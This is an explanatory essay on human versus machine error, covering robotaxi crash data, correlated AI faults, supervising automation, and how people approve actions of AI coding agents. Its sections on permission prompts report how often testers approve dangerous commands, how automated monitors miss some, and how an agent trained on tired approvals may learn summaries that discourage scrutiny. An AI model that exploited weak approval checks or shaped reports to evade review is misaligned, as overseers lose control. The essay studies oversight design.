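Estimates of human error rates are also very uncertain. In an example from Kelly and Boring's course, a central estimate of 0.001 has a plausible range of 0.0002 to 0.005. If a firm had measured its machine's error rate at 0.0008, it couldn't tell from the human estimate whether the machine or the person made fewer errors.

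### One hundred steps

Small error probabilities add up over a long job. If each of *n* steps has an error probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.003 and 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 26%. If an independent checker catches 90% of errors, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.0003 per step and about 3% over all 100 steps. The table gives the other THERP figures for working from a list.

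| How the operator works | Error probability per step | Chance of at least one error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each item, with a checker who catches 90% of errors | 0.0003 | 3% |
| Ticks off each item | 0.003 | 26% |
| Uses the list without ticking | 0.01 | 63% |
| Has a procedure but does not use it | 0.05 | 99% |

Ticking items off costs almost nothing and cuts the risk from 63% to 26%. A firm that compares a new machine with a badly run manual process will credit the machine with gains it could have made by having workers tick items off.

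The 90% catch rate is realistic for a checker with written materials, whose chance of missing an error is 0.1 in THERP, but only if the checker is independent of the operator. If the checker's errors are closely linked to the operator's, THERP raises the probability of a miss from *N* to (1 + *N*)/2, here from 0.1 to 0.55. The chance of an error surviving 100 steps is then 15%. Garza and colleagues' figures also suggest that a second pass catches fewer errors than people hope. The error rate with double typing was about half the rate with single typing, although the two figures come from different studies.

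Kelly and Boring describe a 1991 case in which a check had almost no chance of catching the error. A physicist preparing a cancer patient's radiotherapy picked up another patient's chart and entered the treatment from it. The physicist and a doctor then compared the machine's printout with the chart, and the two matched because both were for the wrong patient. After treatment began, an observer happened to ask how long it would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half, but the physicist said more than 400 seconds, so the doctor rechecked the chart and found the mistake. By then the patient's lips had received an unintended dose of radiation.

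### The claim that people cause 94% of crashes

Advocates of self-driving cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The usual source is *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, of a survey of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, also traces the idea to a 1979 study in which driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents.

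Investigators in the NHTSA survey assigned each crash a single "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, with the rest unknown. The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and the agency cautions that it is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2020).

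Suppose a driver with worn tyres comes to a wet bend that has no warning sign, brakes too late and leaves the road. Better tyres, a sign or a different road surface might each have prevented the crash, but the survey records only one critical reason per crash, and here it would be the late braking because that came last. So the 94% doesn't mean that safer roads and vehicles could prevent only 4% of crashes, or that self-driving cars would avoid 94% of them. About a third of the drivers' critical reasons were bad decisions, such as going too fast for the conditions, and self-driving software could also choose the wrong speed.

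Kelly and Boring quote a 1994 handbook that attributes 60–87% of airline accidents, 80–90% of chemical industry accidents and 90% of accidents at sea to human error. The wide range for airlines suggests that the estimate depends partly on how investigators classify what they find.

Blaming the last person to act also hides faults that existed long before. Reliability analysts call these latent errors, and call the errors that set off an accident active errors. Kelly and Boring's course includes a count of both kinds in 37 events at nuclear plants. Analysts found 19 design deficiencies, 18 inadequate procedures and 17 cases of inadequate maintenance, all latent, but only 7 incorrect operator actions that were active errors. Among reports by 40 inspection teams, 83% identified problems with management and organisation, 58% with system design and 38% with individuals.

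A firm that removes the operator keeps its designers and managers, whose mistakes could also be called human error. It also gives them a more complicated system to design and manage.

### Failures that people prevent

Accident records include the times operators failed but leave out most of the times they prevented an accident. The observer's question in the radiotherapy room stopped a much larger overdose, yet the case is recorded as an error. Kelly and Boring point out that people notice and correct many of their own potentially serious mistakes, and that these rarely appear in statistics.

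The share of accidents attributed to human error can be a misleading guide to whether automation would make a plant safer. In a hypothetical plant, equipment develops a dangerous fault 1,000 times a year. Operators correct 980 of these faults and miss 20, and they cause another 30 accidents through their own errors. The plant has 50 accidents a year, and investigators can attribute all of them to human error. The owner then installs a control system that makes no errors of its own but corrects only 90% of the faults, so the plant now has 100 accidents a year.

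In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA roughly estimated how often pilots handle aircraft malfunctions successfully. They combined accident statistics with an earlier finding that pilots deal with a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, and calculated that pilots handled a malfunction successfully about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. Most of those malfunctions would probably not have caused a crash even if the pilots had done nothing, so the number of prevented crashes is much smaller. Nobody knows how much smaller, which makes it hard to use the accident figures to argue for removing pilots.

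Before it removes anyone, a firm can get better evidence about its own process by logging, for some months, each time an operator steps in and what would have happened otherwise. The log still reflects how operators behave when they are doing the work, and people who mostly watch a machine make different kinds of errors.

### Waymo's crash record

Driving is the best-documented case of a machine doing a job people also do. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common.

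Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles on similar roads in the areas where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers on the first 56.7 million miles.

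Waymo makes a large upward adjustment to the human rate because drivers don't report every crash to the police. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink to about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result. Researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Injury crashes were 81% less common for Waymo.

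Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very weak evidence, because the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

One criticism of robotaxi injury figures is that the cars often drive without passengers, so fewer people are there to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from all US operators and found that the car was empty in about half of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 66% of those involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of those involving driverless cars, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. But empty cars can't fully explain Waymo's lower injury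 rate. Even if the rate were twice as high with every car occupied, it would still be 64% below the human rate.

A more serious objection is that the comparison is with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers this far too low a standard. Waymo says that it uses the average to measure the effect on existing traffic, and that no public data would allow a comparison with taxi drivers. A taxi firm replacing sober professionals therefore can't assume an 82% improvement.

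The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Other drivers may be causing many of Waymo's remaining crashes. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in the IIHS study Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers.

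There is still little data on deaths. The safety researcher Phil Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo, at its then rate of 50,000 rides a week, might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. Waymo now gives more than ten times as many rides, which would shorten the time needed to about two years if the rides are of similar length.

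All of this evidence is about one company. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common measure for safety claims, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other operator publishes its driverless mileage. A poor system can crash far more often than people do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

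Even Waymo's past record is an imperfect guide to its present cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) cites the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who points out that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove most of the miles.

### Counting errors by severity

Waymo separates minor injuries from serious ones, but many comparisons of office work count all errors alike. Suppose a clerk and a machine both get 2% of invoices wrong. Each of the clerk's errors costs $20 to correct, for an expected loss of $0.40 per invoice. The machine makes $20 errors on 1.9% of invoices, but on 0.1% it pays a fraudulent supplier $5,000. Its expected loss is $5.38 per invoice, more than thirteen times the clerk's.

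Medicine offers one of the better comparisons of human and machine errors by severity. In *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), David Wu and colleagues took 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers tested 31 AI models. The worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases, but the best were safer than generalist doctors by an average of 9.7 percentage points.

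About 77% of the models' harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. This matters if a person will review the output, because the reviewer has no text to question when a recommendation is missing. The models are from 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date, but any firm whose own experts can grade mistakes could use the method.

### Shared faults

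Two processes can have the same average error rate and the same cost per error but carry different risks. People's errors are fairly varied. One clerk might misread a 7, while another skips a line. Copies of one AI system have the same faults, so if one copy mishandles an input, the others are likely to mishandle it too.

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 invoices a day. Its clerks get 0.3% of them wrong, independently of one another. That is 30 errors on an average day, and a day with more than 50 would be very unusual. A machine normally gets 0.1% wrong, or 10 a day. On one day in 100, however, a problem such as a new invoice format causes it to get another 20%, or 2,000 invoices, wrong. Over time, the machine also averages 30 errors a day.

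The standard deviation of the number of errors in a day, which measures how widely the daily figure varies, is

√( *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] )

where *n* is the number of invoices, *p* the average error rate and *ρ* the correlation between errors on any two invoices handled that day. For the clerks *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is about 5.5 errors. For the machine *ρ* is about 0.13, and the standard deviation is about 199.

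A firm could easily miss this in a trial. Over 20 working days, there is an 82% chance that no bad day occurs, and the machine then appears to make a third as many errors as the clerks. Over a year of 250 working days, there is a 92% chance of at least one bad day. If every error costs the same, the firm's expected loss is the same with the machine as with the clerks. But 2,000 wrong payments in one day may exceed the firm's cash, or take so long to correct that each one costs more. A software fault nearly destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

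In a mild example on 5 November 2026, Sataua reports, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets. A taxi firm can take one driver off the road for a dangerous mistake, but it may have to stop all its cars if the fault is in software they share. The 82% figure excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed this problem.

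Shared errors can also be biased in the same direction, so that averaging more cases doesn't cancel them out. Jang used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify crash reports written by the companies that operate the cars. The model was right about which vehicle had struck the other in 87% of cases. But in the 26 crashes where physical evidence showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, the model was right in only 7, because it tended to follow the company's wording. A researcher who relied on its answers would have made driverless cars look better than they are.

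People share faults too, though usually to a lesser degree. Clerks who learned from the same faulty manual will make the same mistake, and one person's errors in a single emergency are often linked. In an example from Kelly and Boring's course, an operator has a 1% chance of failing to close one valve and, after that failure, a 50% chance of failing to close a second, so the chance that both stay open is 0.5%. If the two failures were independent, at 1% each, it would be only 0.01%.

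One advantage of shared faults is that a single repair can reach every copy at once, whereas a firm has to retrain people one by one. This helps only if the repair works. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, but according to the California regulator, its cars continued to enter construction zones.

Firms can also combine systems that have different faults. Wu and colleagues found that different AI models working together gave safer medical advice than a single model, by 8 percentage points on average. Running the same model several times is a weaker safeguard, because the copies tend to agree even when they are wrong.

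## People as supervisors of automation: when the human check adds value

Many firms that automate a process keep a person to catch the machine's mistakes. This supervisor is useful only if they notice faults and correct them without spoiling too much of the machine's correct work. The arrangement seems cheap, since sharing one supervisor among ten machines still saves 90% of the labour cost.

### Bainbridge's ironies

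In 1983 Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the job by hand. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in the plant. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

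Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Operators who have only watched for a long time may handle the controls like beginners. They also take over after something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

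The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In plants under manual control, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process's current state. A supervisor who has to act within a minute of an alarm has no time for that and must decide with very little information.

Supervising a machine is hard even when someone else does the repairs. The firm installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, a controller can keep the level steady by letting in more water, and the supervisor sees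 nothing unusual until the inlet valve is fully open.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She attributes this to monitoring being boring but very responsible work that gives people no chance to acquire or keep the skills the responsibility requires.

Bainbridge's argument is mostly reasoning from studies of plant operators. She did not compare accident rates in automated and manual plants, so her paper is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails.

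### Why supervisors miss faults

Four different problems can make a supervisor ineffective, and a remedy for one can do nothing for another.

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when it stops working. Making the operator keep a log helps less than one might expect, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

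Loss of skill takes much longer. A supervisor may spot a fault at once but not know what to do about it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about people who learn a job alongside an AI agent and may never become expert enough to correct it.

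Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect even skilled supervisors in the first minute of a shift. Supervisors are more likely to agree with the machine if they see its answer before forming an opinion, so one remedy is for them to record their own answer first.

Approval fatigue, by contrast, affects supervisors who are constantly busy with requests that are nearly all harmless. More alarms would help a supervisor who has lost vigilance, but they would make approval fatigue worse.

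### The net value of a supervisor

A supervisor adds value by catching faults and destroys value by overriding correct outputs. Per case, the net value is

*V* = *q* · *d* · *C*ₘ − *w* · *C*ₐ

where *q* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *d* the share of those faults that the supervisor catches and puts right, and *w* the share of all outputs that are correct but that the supervisor wrongly overrides. *C*ₘ is the cost of a missed fault and *C*ₐ the cost of a wrong override.

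Suppose a machine gets 1 case in 1,000 wrong. The supervisor catches 30% of these errors but wrongly overrides the machine in 1 case in 2,000. In a million cases, the supervisor removes 300 errors and adds 500, so the process ends up with 1,200 errors instead of 1,000. The supervisor therefore helps only if an uncorrected machine error is more than about 1.67 times as harmful as a wrong override.

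For invoices, it usually is. If a missed duplicate costs $200 and wrongly stopping a good invoice costs $15, as before, the supervisor's check is worth $52,500 per million invoices, or about five cents each. At $40 an hour, that pays for less than five seconds of the supervisor's time. The table shows how the value changes with the machine's fault rate.

| Machine's fault rate | Faults caught per million | Wrong overrides per million | Net value per million |
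|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 500 | $592,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 500 | $52,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 500 | −$1,500 |

A supervisor who is useful beside a poor machine can therefore do harm beside a good one without getting worse at the job. In practice both of the supervisor's rates would probably change, because people who have learned to trust a machine override it less often but also watch it less closely.

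The severity of the remaining faults matters as much as their number. If the machine's one fault in 10,000 is a $5,000 payment to a fraudster, a supervisor who catches 30 of them saves $150,000 and is again well worth employing.

Few firms know *d* for their own supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the machine's output and counting how many the supervisor catches. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A firm should therefore plant only a few errors, so it will need months to get a reliable figure. It can estimate *w* faster by having a second expert review a sample of the supervisor's overrides.

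### Experiments on people working with AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

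On average, the combinations of people and automated systems did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The loss was 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options, as a supervisor does when approving or rejecting something. On tasks that involved creating content, the combinations did better than the better of the two alone by 0.19, though this gain could be due to chance.

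The results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. In one experiment, the AI identified 73% of fake hotel reviews correctly, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

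These experiments do not directly test supervision as most firms practise it. People get plenty of practice at disagreeing with an AI that is wrong in 27% of cases, whereas a supervisor whose machine fails once in 1,000 cases may wait days for a fault. The results are therefore strong evidence about people's judgement, but they show very little about whether people stay alert when faults are rare.

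The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second estimate uses only a small part of the data, because just 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

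#### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why experts given good advice can do worse than the advice itself. They asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

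The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own estimates towards them, closing 18% of the gap, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took 4% longer. Confident predictions that a disease was absent helped the radiologists, while uncertain predictions did harm. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

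Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 would mean taking the evidence at face value. This is the opposite of automation bias. Underweighting good advice wastes some of its value, but can't by itself leave anyone worse off than having no advice.

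The damage came instead from the radiologists treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI also gives 60%, based on the same shadow. If the two estimates were independent, together they would justify 69%. But the AI's estimate adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 60%.

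Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether a radiologist, the AI or both should read each X-ray for one condition, cloudy areas in the lung. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist and the AI together. The AI system dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would presumably take a larger share of the cases.

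#### Conversation and one-way advice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found more encouraging results when people could talk to the AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o raised their score by about 24 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% by itself, raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone.

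Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong, as automation bias predicts. They gained when the AI was right, but achieved only 21–38% of the improvement they would have made by always picking the better answer.

This is consistent with the radiologists paying too little attention to the AI, because people can follow a machine too little on average and still follow it in the wrong cases. The contrast between the two experiments also matters for the design of a supervisor's job, since a supervisor who can only click "approve" or "reject" is in much the same position as the people who couldn't reply. However, the experiments used different questions and different AI systems, so conversation may not explain the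 whole difference.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best result for people and AI working together comes from a trial in ordinary medical practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on about 106,000 Swedish women who had breast screening in 2021 and 2022. For half the women, chosen at random, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

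Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, and the radiologists with AI had less reading work.

The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number diagnosed between screenings should have fallen by much more than 0.2 per 1,000, so some of them would probably have caused symptoms later or never.

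The trial is strong evidence that radiologists using AI do better than two radiologists without it. It can't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an extra opinion on cases they were reading anyway, while the Swedish system also directed radiologists' time towards the mammograms that most needed it. That fits the 2026 meta-analysis's finding that dividing the work helps, though the trial did not test the sorting separately from the help with detection.

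### How people approve the actions of AI agents

Supervising an AI agent often means answering many permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

An approval rate alone can't show whether the human check works. If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber took the 93% approval rate as an admission that the check does not work, but judging that requires knowing how many dangerous requests people approve.

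Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people refuse dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

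Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, although people who approve requests quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Developers protecting their own work may well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to do far better to match the automated check.

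In the experiment, tired people also added little to a good automated check. The check missed 116 of the commands, and people caught 6 of those, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. To value its last human check, a firm should therefore measure *d* on the faults that get past the other checks, since these may be harder to spot than the average fault.

Even an attentive supervisor can miss a problem when the approval request does not make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the request was unclear about what the action would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks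 routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

People seem to ration their attention sensibly to some extent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) looked harder at requests that were risky, unexpected or made in unfamiliar settings. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do this more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They have moved from approving every command to monitoring the agent and stepping in, which may be a better use of their time.

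The value of a human check also depends on what the person is reviewing. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Many of those rejections probably reflected what the user wanted rather than safety concerns. But users can judge a plan because they know the purpose of the work better than the agent does.

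### Redesigning the check or dropping it

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that firms should redesign the supervisor's role. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI wears away the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision needs. They add that the damage can spread if developers train an agent on users' approvals. When tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to produce smooth summaries that discourage a closer look.

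Their remedies include having people commit to an answer before they see the agent's, and grouping related actions so that a person reviews a finished piece of work once. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. The person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. Monitoring how quickly supervisors approve things can reveal fatigue, but it is also workplace surveillance, and supervisors who know about it can get around it by waiting before they click.

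One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations can help, but note that tired people don't read them closely and that a wrong explanation can be persuasive. They give good reasons to expect the remedies to work, but don't test those remedies on people supervising agents. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

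The opposing conclusion is that a firm should drop a weak human check and put the effort elsewhere. Anthropic did roughly this when it made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. In an earlier test on real actions, that check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 cases. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way.

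An automated check should be judged by its net value, just as a human check is. Anthropic's system has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flags. The first stage alone would miss 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly block 8.5% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would stop about 10 more dangerous actions in every 100,000 than using both stages, but would also block about 8,100 more harmless ones. Dropping the second stage is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does nearly 800 times as much harm as a wrong block.

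A weak check can also do harm by making a system look safer than it is, since a firm that counts a 13.6% check as a safeguard may skip a better one. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing when nobody has shown that the human has any effect. It cites the researcher Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the results.

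The evidence for dropping the human check is strongest where the machine makes the decision better than the person, the person has no information that the machine lacks, and there are dozens of requests to review. Approving an agent's individual commands meets all three conditions. Unless the law requires a person to approve them, a firm should usually automate that check and ask people to make fewer decisions.

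The evidence for redesign is strongest where people are better at the task or know something the machine doesn't. For example, the radiologists had clinical histories, and a user knows what a plan is for. The Swedish trial suggests that people can also do well when a machine decides which cases most need their attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says its automated check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action. A firm could therefore act on both conclusions by having its engineers review the plan and the final release instead of approving each command.

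Keeping a supervisor for rare emergencies means paying for regular practice. Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator. She noted that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. She preferred an automatic shutdown for processes that can safely stop. No amount of training is enough when a failure unfolds within seconds, so the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

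## Speed and direct exchange between machines

A person who must approve each case limits how fast a process can run, even if every approval is correct. Suppose a machine takes nine minutes to prepare a case and a person takes one minute to approve it, for a total of ten minutes. If the firm makes the machine 100 times faster, the total falls to 1.09 minutes, and the person's approval accounts for 92% of it. Making the machine even faster cannot bring the total below one minute.

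This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the original time becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

In the example, *f* is 0.9 and *k* is 100, so the process runs about 9.2 times as fast. With an infinitely fast machine it would run 10 times as fast.

In the 1960s, some colleagues of the computer designer Gene Amdahl hoped to make computers faster by having many processors work side by side. Amdahl (1967) objected that about 40% of the instructions in a typical job were data housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Even if engineers halved that share, the remaining 20% would limit the computer to five times its original speed. Amdahl was writing about processors, but his argument applies to any process with a step that nobody can speed up.

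### The value of a saved minute

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern applies Amdahl's law to human oversight. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, faster software can at most double the overall speed. The gain from removing the person grows as the machine improves, and Gwern argues that it may eventually justify using an AI that is worse than the person in many other respects.

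The table shows how many cycles a process completes in eight hours if each cycle must finish before the next begins, with and without a one-minute approval.

| Machine time per cycle | Person's share of the total time | Cycles with approval | Cycles without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 10% | 48 | 53 |
| 54 seconds | 53% | 253 | 533 |
| 5.4 seconds | 92% | 440 | 5,333 |
| 0.54 seconds | 99% | 476 | 53,333 |

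Removing the person adds about five cycles a day with the slowest machine and more than 52,000 with the fastest, but it saves one minute per cycle in every row. *D*, the value of the delay saved per case, therefore doesn't rise just because the machine is faster. Gwern's argument works only if the firm can use the extra cycles or gains something from being faster than its competitors.

High-speed trading meets both conditions. A firm that spots a mispriced share can profit only until someone else buys it, and there is always another trade to make. Gwern writes that no firm in this business could put many people in its loops and stay profitable, which also makes it hard for anyone to step in when the software fails, as it did at Knight Capital.

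Paying invoices is different, because one supplier's invoice doesn't have to wait for another's. The machine can prepare the next invoice while a person approves the last one, and a firm that needs more approvals can hire more approvers, so the approver is mainly a labour cost. But hiring has limits. Gwern gives the example of the US Air Force, which has struggled to find and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

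A firm can also save most of the time while keeping a person in the process. If the person approves only one cycle in 20 on the 5.4-second machine, the average cycle falls from 65 seconds to 8.4, which is 95% of the reduction from removing approvals entirely.

Much of the delay that people cause is time spent waiting for them to be available, so a machine's constant availability is often a better reason to use it than its speed. Suppose requests arrive at random throughout the week and the approver works from nine to five on weekdays. About 76% of requests then arrive when nobody is at work, and the average request waits about 15 hours for an approval that takes a minute. The firm could staff the post around the clock, but that would cost several times as much.

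Faster processing has little or no value when a deadline or a slower step determines when the whole process finishes. A firm with 30 days to pay an invoice gains nothing by approving it in one minute instead of ten. If an order takes ten minutes to process and two days to deliver, instant processing would get the goods to the customer only about 0.3% sooner.

### Advanced chess

Gwern's chess example is mainly about errors. In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the engine's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Eventually people did little more than prepare openings.

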